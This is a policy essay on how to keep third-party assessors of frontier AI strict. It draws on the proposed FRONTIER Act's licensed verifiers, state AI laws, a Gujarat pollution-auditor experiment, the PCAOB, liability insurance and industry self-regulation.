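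In the model, companies race in pairs for a large prize. An unsafe company works faster, 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but has a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Leaving aside some small short-term income, two safe companies expect about 49 units each, while two unsafe ones expect about 30 each if nobody is checking, so both would do better if both were safe. But a safe company with an unsafe rival loses the race and has a net loss of 1 unit, so companies tend to become unsafe over time. Bova and colleagues call situations like this the dilemma zone.

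A capable regulator changes the outcome by slowing any unsafe company it catches to half the speed of a safe one. A safe company with an unsafe rival now expects about 39 units, compared with about 19 if it were also unsafe. Safety is also the better choice when the rival is safe.

Regulators still need a reason to invest. Under what Bova and colleagues call a bounty incentive, the government pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. Under a vigilant incentive, the government pays by default and takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company. The table shows a regulator's profit when the payment is 1.2 units.

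| How companies behave | Bounty, regulator invests | Bounty, regulator does not | Vigilant, regulator invests | Vigilant, regulator does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator invests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most. A regulator that invests deters its companies from behaving unsafely, so it catches no violations and earns no bounty. It would do better to save the 1 unit it spent, but then the companies would become unsafe again. A larger bounty would not help, because bounties pay for reported violations, and the regulator's most useful work, deterrence, leaves none to report.

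The vigilant incentive pays for deterrence. In the bottom row, the regulator that invests keeps its 1.2 units and makes a profit of 0.2. The regulator that saves money lets unsafe companies through, loses the payment and ends with 0. If a regulator that does not invest can never catch anyone, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of doing the job well. If it sometimes catches companies by luck, the payment must be larger. The condition is

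g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²),

where g is the payment, r_l and r_h are the profits of a low-quality and a high-quality regulator before any payment, and p_l is the low-quality regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. With a profit gap of 1, the payment must exceed 1 if p_l is zero, and about 1.33 if p_l is 50%.

Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy whoever is earning more and occasionally try something new. With bounties, regulators stopped investing and companies in the dilemma zone stayed unsafe, as if there were no regulatory market. With vigilant incentives, regulators in that zone often invested and companies often behaved safely.

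The improvement was incomplete, partly because of the payoffs in the top row of the table. If companies become safe out of habit, a lazy regulator collects 1.2 units and a diligent one only 0.2, so regulators grow complacent. Companies notice, and unsafe behaviour returns for a while. A larger payment keeps more regulators diligent, but diligent regulators also punish companies for taking some risks that, in the model, are worth taking for faster progress.

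Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government that regulates companies directly and is just as good at catching unsafe behaviour. The government removed unsafe behaviour from the dilemma zone entirely, which the market did not. But it also slowed down companies whose risks were worth taking, and the market did much better there. This advantage may be small for catastrophic risks, because Bova and colleagues found that excessive regulation stops being an important concern once unsafe AI harms outsiders enough, for instance by 20% of the benefit of getting new AI early.

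Some objections to bounties don't depend on the model. A regulator paid per violation might exaggerate violations or invent them, especially when companies are behaving well. If evaluators win fame and future work by reporting alarming behaviour, those rewards act as a bounty even without government payments. An evaluator whose presence keeps a lab careful may then have nothing alarming to report and so go unrewarded.

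The model matches each company with a regulator, and the company cannot leave for a more lenient one, which is an important limitation for anyone worried about forum shopping. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators that they think will judge them favourably, and the profit gap between careful and careless regulators partly represents this. If companies' preference for leniency widened the profit gap from 1 to 3, a government payment of 1.2 would no longer be enough, and the government would have to offer more than 3.

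Vigilant incentives also require a government that can find the unsafe behaviour a regulator missed. If it rarely can, lazy regulators keep their money. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this and say that governments need a strong ability of their own to monitor AI. They also suspect that firms may be reluctant to enter a business where a single missed violation could ruin them.

### The FRONTIER Act

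Congress is considering a bill that resembles a vigilant incentive, but with a licence instead of a payment. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. A risk counts as catastrophic if the harm would be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

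The heaviest duties would fall on "very large frontier developers". These companies have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, over the previous three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) for continuous assessment and undergo a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety framework, much as in Illinois. Smaller frontier developers that had spent at least $1 billion would need only the yearly audit.

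Unlike the yearly auditor, an IVO also judges whether the lab's safety measures are good enough. If a lab promised only one week of outside attacks on its safeguards, the IVO could report that one week was not enough.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan covering its proposed benchmarks and methods, how it would prescribe and check repairs, how it would keep up with new technology, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The Under Secretary would also write minimum requirements for all assessments.

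The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence after finding that models the IVO had verified failed to keep risk acceptable. The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair, and that the failure happened because the lab did not make the repair. Suppose a simple trick defeated a model's filters. An IVO that had missed the trick or recommended a fix that failed would lose its licence, but one that had reported the trick and recommended a working fix would keep it if the lab had ignored the advice. Other grounds for revocation include misleading plans, lost independence and obsolete methods.

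This exception gives an IVO a reason to report problems in writing. A favourable report may please the lab, but it offers no defence if the model later fails. The exception could also encourage IVOs to list every conceivable fault, although vague warnings would not protect them, because each warning must come with an adequate repair.

### Reports and independence

An IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the lab at the same time, at least every six months. The lab would then have 14 days to tell the IVO what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations, and the IVO would have seven days to say in a signed opinion whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab would have to send the opinion to the government and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The Under Secretary could review redactions that officials considered too broad.

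These terms are stronger than most that evaluators have negotiated. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. Under the bill, officials would see the whole report before the lab could edit anything. An IVO would also have a right to unredacted records, staff and systems, and its report would have to describe any material limits on its access. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it.

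Simultaneous delivery applies only to the finished report. The bill does not forbid an IVO from discussing a draft with the lab beforehand. Some discussion is useful because the lab can correct factual mistakes, but it also lets the lab ask for gentler wording.

The bill leaves most of the rules on independence to the Under Secretary, who would write conflict-of-interest rules and make IVOs disclose their funding and revenue. The lead assessor would certify that the IVO had no conflicts. For the yearly auditors, the bill itself forbids payment that depends on results, and it bars auditors and the companies they audit from having a financial interest in each other. It contains no such ban for IVOs, even though their judgements matter more, but the Under Secretary could add one. Until then, it is unclear whether Accenture could assess Anthropic, as it is under Illinois's law.

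The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to study the IVO market every year. The GAO would count the licensed IVOs, check whether they could meet demand, look for barriers to new entrants and assess threats to IVOs' independence. The bill does not require it to examine whether labs leave strict IVOs for lenient ones, though the annual study would be a good place to do so. The GAO could track which IVO each lab used, how many serious faults each IVO had reported, and whether labs switched after a critical report.

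### Where leniency could still enter

Under the bill, a lab's safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Every IVO has the same written standard, but two honest IVOs could apply it very differently.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. An independent verification organization (IVO) that puts the chance of disaster at 5% expects $50 billion in harm and finds the risk acceptable, while one that puts it at 15% expects $150 billion and does not. Nobody has enough experience of such disasters to prove either estimate wrong, and the forecast of benefits is also debatable. A lab could reasonably prefer the first IVO without asking it to cheat.

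The definition can also let a lab skip cheap improvements. If the chance of disaster were 5% and a $1 million filter would reduce it to 1%, the filter would prevent $40 billion in expected harm. But the definition would not require the filter, because the model's benefits already exceed the expected harm without it. The definition also allows more risk as models become more valuable. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements could include particular safeguards or tests, which would close part of this gap.

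Those minimum requirements may matter more than anything else in the licensing system. Each IVO would choose its own methods, and a barely adequate plan would earn the same licence as an excellent one. In New York, competition between stations had almost no effect where the rules left mechanics little room to manipulate a car's test. Detailed requirements for AI assessments could limit the effect of competition the same way. But they would also reduce the freedom to invent better tests, which is the main reason to have IVOs compete.

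The threat to revoke a licence also has a weakness, because it depends on someone establishing that a verified model failed. A disaster would not settle this, since even an acceptable risk sometimes ends badly, and a careless IVO could go years without one. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings, which is one of the bill's best protections, and could consult expert panels on revocations. How well these measures worked would depend on money and staff.

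An IVO's financial incentive to work carefully depends on how likely the government is to discover a cursory review. Suppose, for illustration, that an IVO earns $10 million a year from its licence and that careful work costs $2 million more than a cursory review. If being caught would cost it one year's earnings, careful work pays only when the chance of discovery is above 20%. If strictness also brings a 30% chance of losing the client, the expected cost of careful work rises to $5 million, and the chance of discovery must be above 50%. An IVO that expected to stay in business for many years would have more to lose, so a lower chance would be enough.

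A lab's ability to switch IVOs is therefore a real concern. The bill has no provision for the government to assign IVOs, and it does not stop a lab from replacing one that criticised it. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that labs would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, as they would under similar state proposals. It favours mandatory liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money on the assessment.

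An official might also be reluctant to revoke an IVO's licence if only two or three IVOs existed, since the labs it served would quickly need a replacement. The bill requires revocation only after the Under Secretary makes the relevant finding, and a reluctant official could delay that finding.

The bill gives a licensed IVO immunity from claims over catastrophic harm caused by a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion to a cyberattack could not sue a careless IVO if nobody was hurt. The argument for immunity is that no assessor could pay for a catastrophe, and few firms might apply for a licence without it. But Hadfield and Clark list protection from liability among the things that went wrong with rating agencies. The bill does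 provide the government oversight that those agencies lacked, but more would depend on the quality of that oversight because IVOs would have little to fear from lawsuits.

Even a strict IVO might have limited influence over a determined lab. A lab that denied access or failed to respond to a report would face a fine of up to $1 million a day. But the bill does not expressly require labs to carry out the IVO's recommendations, though the Under Secretary's rules could require some repairs. If an IVO thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. If the fault was serious but less urgent, the lab could accept the criticism and continue as before.

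### Support, criticism and prospects

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, has asked Congress to close that last gap by giving the government more ways to make companies fix known problems before a catastrophe is imminent. Otherwise, Fathom strongly supports the bill. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that nobody can write perfect rules for such a fast-moving technology, and that competing verifiers who are accountable for real results will do better. Because Fathom is partly praising its own idea, its criticism of the bill may be more informative than its support.

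Labs may find parts of this approach acceptable. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said in September that large AI developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure, transparency and outside auditing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The two groups could still disagree about who should choose the auditor and how strict the audit should be.

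Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the June draft that preceded the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The loudest argument, however, has been about state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. If the federal licensing system turned out to be lax, a state could not make up for it with a stricter one.

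On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary under which state laws that protect people better than the federal law would survive, and the federal law would override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) calls this a federal floor. It adds that Ted Lieu, a Democrat who will join the House leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing and audits and would reject any bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling. A floor would let a state require 20 days of testing even if federal rules required only five, and the California effect might then spread the longer test.

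Ten days later the new text had still not appeared, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members are technology companies, wants a single national standard, and a floor would provide much less uniformity. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November. He had also suggested that Congress might combine it with other AI bills for a vote in December. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. This improves the prospects of a floor, but it is uncertain what will happen to the IVO provisions.

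### Connecticut, California and protection in court

Connecticut's broad AI law, SB 5, sets up a multi-year pilot that uses IVOs. Governor Ned Lamont signed it in the spring of 2026, although CCIA had asked him to veto it. California's legislature considered a related bill, SB 813, which failed. The two measures, both described in AI Frontiers, differ mainly in how much legal protection a company would get for being certified.

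| | FRONTIER Act | Connecticut's pilot | California's SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the verifiers | A new federal under secretary | The state consumer-protection department, which may approve up to five | The state attorney general |
| What certification does for a company in court | The bill grants the company no protection | It helps, but is not a complete shield | It would have shielded the company from tort liability |
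| Status in early December 2026 | Sponsors are revising it | Law | Failed |

SB 813 would have given AI developers a shield against tort liability, the legal duty to pay people they have harmed, if they met standards set by a private organisation that the attorney general had accredited. The shield could attract labs that would otherwise refuse any outside standard. But if every accredited organisation's certificate brought the same shield, labs would have a strong reason to seek the one that was easiest to get. The shield would also stop victims from challenging a weak standard in court, leaving the attorney general as the main safeguard.

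Suppose a lab expects lawsuits to cost it $40 million a year. A lenient IVO's certificate costs $1 million and a strict IVO's costs $15 million, mostly because of delays. If either certificate removes the whole risk of lawsuits, the lenient one saves the lab $39 million and the strict one saves $25 million, so the lab chooses the lenient IVO.

Partial protection can make the strict IVO the better choice for the lab if courts consider how rigorous each certificate is. If judges give the lenient certificate little weight, it might reduce the lab's expected costs by only a quarter, or $10 million, while the strict one reduces them by three quarters, or $30 million. After paying for the certificate, the lab would gain $9 million from the lenient IVO or $15 million from the strict one. But if judges cannot tell the two apart and either certificate halves the expected costs, the lab would gain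 $19 million from the lenient IVO and only $5 million from the strict one.

Connecticut's approach allows courts to reward stricter IVOs, but only if lawyers can show them how the IVOs differ. Published reports of what each IVO tested, how long it took and what it could not see would make this much easier. With at most five IVOs, the state could also compare them directly, for example by sending them all the same model and seeing which faults each found.

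## Rules that limit the lab's choice of assessor

Licensing can keep the worst verifiers off the market, but a lab could still pick the most lenient one that remains. Another option is to take that choice away from the lab. Economists tested this approach on factories in Gujarat, India, where private auditors measure pollution.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 Gujarat has made its more polluting factories hire an auditor to measure their air and water pollution three times a year. The factories chose and paid the auditors. The rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator revoke dishonest auditors' certificates. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably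 not taking all the measurements.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers and the state regulator changed this system for about half of 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers based auditors' pay on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate to 52,500 for those whose readings best matched the colleges'.

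Near the end, the colleges repeated measurements at some factories under the old system too. The table shows how many readings for airborne particles were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the particle limit, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%.

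Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories under the new one. The reform therefore worked mainly by changing how auditors behaved, and much less by replacing bad auditors with good ones. This is encouraging for AI, which has few assessors to choose from, but it also suggests that good assessors could become lenient under bad terms.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the fall at 28%. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times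 the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Factories seem to have changed their behaviour in response to honest reports only where they expected the regulator to act on them.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The changes also depend on one another. An auditor who earned more but faced no checks could keep the extra money without reporting more accurately. With checks alone, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get hired again. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect, but something else could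 have changed at the same time.

The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and the colleges checking them might eventually collude. The results still convinced Gujarat's regulator to extend the reform. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research, the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 and introduced them in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so officials cannot choose a friendly one for a factory.

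### What would carry over to AI

The central fund would be the easiest part to copy. Suppose each of the five leading labs needs two audits a year at $1 million each, and a second assessor repeats one audit in five. The total cost is $12 million a year, or $2.4 million per lab, which is less than 0.5% of the revenue of any lab large enough to fall under Illinois's audit law. Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources of money, including an industry levy and payments from insurers or business customers. They do not recommend one, because there is little evidence on how such arrangements perform. The Gujarat experiment is one of the few sources of evidence.

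Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and they all measured the same pollutants. AI assessors specialise, so a random draw might send experts on biological weapons to examine a lab's defences against hackers. If officials drew only from assessors with the right skills, they might have just one or two to choose from. A lab would also meet the same assessors repeatedly, and could treat a lenient one better next time.

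Learning how a lab works takes longer than measuring a factory's waste water. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in fields such as financial auditing, where they need time to understand a client. A long term that the lab could not end early would protect the assessor's income, but its access to models and staff would need legal backing. In Gujarat, factories that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of their water and electricity, yet about three in ten submitted nothing in a given year.

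Repeat checks would work well for some AI tests and badly for others. A second team could try to break a model's safeguards a week after the first and compare the results. But two assessors who agreed that a model was unlikely to help cause a pandemic might both be making the same mistake, and a bonus for agreeing would encourage them to copy each other. Paying auditors for accuracy worked in Gujarat because the colleges could measure the pollution themselves.

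### An overseer for auditors

A government could leave the choice of assessor to the lab but watch the assessors more closely. The United States did this for financial audits after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. Companies still hire their own auditors, but an auditor who is lenient to please a client risks being punished by the board.

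Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI. It would be a nonprofit, so that it could pay more than the government does, but the government would approve its standards. It could fine assessors or revoke their accreditation. It could also have a second auditor redo an audit with the same access, and there are so few labs that it could do this for a large share of all audits. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* adds public registers and published disciplinary decisions, which would help customers learn which assessors to distrust.

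The PCAOB's recent history shows how vulnerable such a body can be. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have cut off its funding and moved its duties to its parent agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as Bramwell reports in *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee*. The board survived, but the SEC has since removed four of its five members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The board's 2026 budget fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million (SEC, 2026).

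In June 2026 the board also proposed to stop requiring the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). It plans to spend less time inspecting individual audits and more inspecting firms' quality control systems (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). An AI overseer that inspected this way could approve an assessor's procedures without noticing that a test that needed 20 days had lasted four.

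Some of these changes may be improvements. Soyoung Ho's *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator* reports that Christina Ho, who served on the board for more than four years, criticises its unchecked spending and inefficient inspections. But the changes show that whoever controls the overseer can make oversight stricter or looser for every auditor at once.

Brundage and colleagues propose making an AI overseer harder to control by giving it varied funding and letting several governments appoint and remove board members. Most of its board might also need to come from outside the AI and auditing industries. A levy alone would not keep the overseer independent. The PCAOB is funded mainly by fees from listed companies and brokers, but the SEC approves those fees every year. An international board would be better protected if the United States were willing to give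 it power over American auditors.

### Mandatory liability insurance

If the law required every lab to insure itself against claims from people its models harmed, the insurer would want to know how dangerous those models were, because it would have to pay the claims. It could hire its own assessor, charge careless labs more and refuse to cover the worst. A lab could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would risk paying more in claims.

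Relying on insurers works only if the lab would otherwise have to pay for the harm it causes. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance is unlikely to make companies bear that cost unless the law holds them liable. A liability shield like the one in California's failed SB 813 would leave the insurer with fewer claims to pay and less reason to care about safety.

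Insurers also struggle to judge the risk. They cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist, according to the think tank CSIS in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Cyber insurers had a similar problem because companies hid attacks to protect their reputations. Most early cyber policies covered only data breaches, because state laws required companies to report them, which gave insurers some figures to work with (Institute for Law & AI). AIG and two other insurers have asked for permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes, according to Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

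Even an insurer with perfect information would have too little at stake in a catastrophe. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that the pool of private American nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million. Suppose an AI policy has the same limit, and a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $500,000. A $10 million safeguard that halved the risk would save the public an average of $500 million a year but the insurer only $250,000, so the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

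One reply is to add money from the government or investors. The government already provides a further layer of cover for nuclear accidents, and CSIS proposes a federal backstop for AI. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which regulators could make compulsory. A separate legal entity would hold investors' money while the lab paid them regular interest. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the investors would lose some or all of their money. The extra money would raise the limit on cover, but investors would have as little data as insurers do. A government backstop could also weaken labs' incentive to reduce risk, unless the government charged riskier labs more for it.

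Another reply is that better assessments would let insurers price the risk. Fortune (2026) carries this argument for the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. It is plausible, but insurance would then depend on good assessors, so it could not replace the rules that keep them strict. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to help most with ordinary failures in the use of AI, and less with the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models. Thomas's account of cyber insurance fits this, since insurers there failed for years and then made their customers safer largely by getting them to install updates and use more than a password to log in.

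### A compulsory industry body

Thomas, a law student at Harvard, would let the labs regulate one another under government supervision. His model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American stockbrokers must join to trade. Members' fees fund its budget of about $1.3 billion. FINRA writes and enforces detailed rules, and the SEC can reject or change them.

For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and make every lab above a certain size join the industry body. Thomas suggests building this body on the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' existing group. The body's experts could update a test immediately, and the agency would have a set period to reverse the change. Larger changes would need public comment and the agency's approval. If a model scored too high on a test of biological risk, the lab would have to run further tests before release. A lab that skipped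 them could be fined or have its model suspended.

Compulsory membership would stop a lab from leaving for an easier standard, and a law could protect the labs from antitrust claims when they agreed on safety rules. Thomas's claim that compulsory membership "directly neutralizes the race to the bottom" goes too far, because a lab that cannot leave can still lobby for weaker rules from inside. If it succeeds, the rules become weaker for everyone.

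An AI self-regulatory body would be at serious risk of capture by its members. FINRA, which oversees US brokerages, has more than 3,000 members, while an AI body might have a dozen, each with a seat on the board. The Frontier Model Forum's current report on outside assessments would also be an awkward starting point for such a body, because it is less demanding than the standards from evaluators and advocates of auditing.

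Thomas replies that labs already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would at least be public. He would add independent directors and strong whistleblower protections. He also thinks officials could watch a dozen labs much more closely than the SEC can watch thousands of brokers. These are reasonable answers if the independent directors have a majority, as they must at FINRA. The supervising agency would still need enough expertise to recognise a weak rule, but it would need fewer experts to judge the labs' drafts than to write every rule itself.

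### Direct government testing

The simplest way to stop a lab from choosing its assessor is to have the government do the assessment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) proposes that federal officials test each covered developer's models and inspect its safety practices from the start. They would check whether the lab followed its own safety framework and whether that framework was good enough. Accredited private verifiers might help later, but only the government could impose binding consequences.

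If the government did all the testing, a lab could not threaten to take its business elsewhere, but the government would need far more staff than it has now. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts the American testing centre's budget at $15 million, above the Associated Press's figure of $10 million, and argues that this is too little for systematic testing. Even after budget cuts, the PCAOB has about 24 times that $15 million to supervise financial auditors.

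Money would not settle what to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework because experts have not agreed on how to evaluate several of the dangers it covers, including loss of control. The framework would have the government centre develop the methods later, with the companies it will measure. The framework also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although several of its main duties depend on the term. The institute compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, under which the government has still not settled which incidents count.

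Public examiners can be lenient too. State bank supervisors became less strict when local unemployment rose, and a government that saw AI as vital to growth might do the same. It could also block a model for political reasons. A fixed levy on labs and a duty to publish results would make quiet interference harder. But an administration that did not want strict testing could appoint someone who agreed, and no private assessor could overrule that person.

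### The case against a single standard

All these designs give one body more control over what counts as safe, and that body could be wrong. Suppose the only official test of biological risk consists of textbook questions, while the real danger is a model that can help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment. Every lab would pass the same bad test. A rival standard with a practical test could have revealed the mistake.

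A single standard could also fall behind as AI changes. Brundage and colleagues want common audit procedures but warn against locking in immature methods. They prefer a broad pool of auditors so that one body's failure does not affect everyone. If an industry or a hostile government captured the only standard-setter, there might be no stricter standard to compare with its own.

These are good arguments for having several assessors, but not for letting the lab choose among them. Federal examiners' ratings showed how lenient some state bank examiners were, and the colleges' measurements showed that readings in Gujarat were false. In both cases, the inspected company had no say in who gave the second opinion.

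### A floor with competition above it

A law could set a minimum that every lab must meet and let competing standards require more. For example, it might require that an outside team, not chosen by the lab, spend a month attacking a model's safeguards. A lab could then hire another assessor for a longer test, or adopt a stricter standard to impress its customers.

Fathom, the nonprofit behind the IVO model, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* for compulsory verification of catastrophic risks and a voluntary system for harms to people and property. It says a competitive marketplace suits the voluntary system better. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* gives examples of what the voluntary system might cover, such as unreliable business agents and chatbots that could steer a teenager towards self-harm. Customers are more likely to notice these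 failures, so competition has a better chance of rewarding good assessors. But catastrophic risks also need new methods, which a compulsory system would have to leave room for.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, the lab chose lenient standard B because it gained 20 from B and only 10 from strict standard A. Suppose a new floor makes B's followers do much more testing, raising B's cost from 10 to 30. If customers now value B at 38, the lab gains 8 from B and 10 from A, so it switches to A. If they assume that any legal standard is good enough and value B at 45, the lab gains 15 from B and stays with it. The public gets the extra testing either way, but in the second case the minimum becomes the normal standard.

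Someone also has to keep raising the minimum standard. Competition above that minimum could help by showing officials what is possible. If a voluntary test found a dangerous flaw that the compulsory tests had missed, officials could make that test compulsory too. A lab might hesitate to pay for a test that could later become compulsory, but if it did, the lab's rivals would also have to pay for it, and the lab would already know how to pass.
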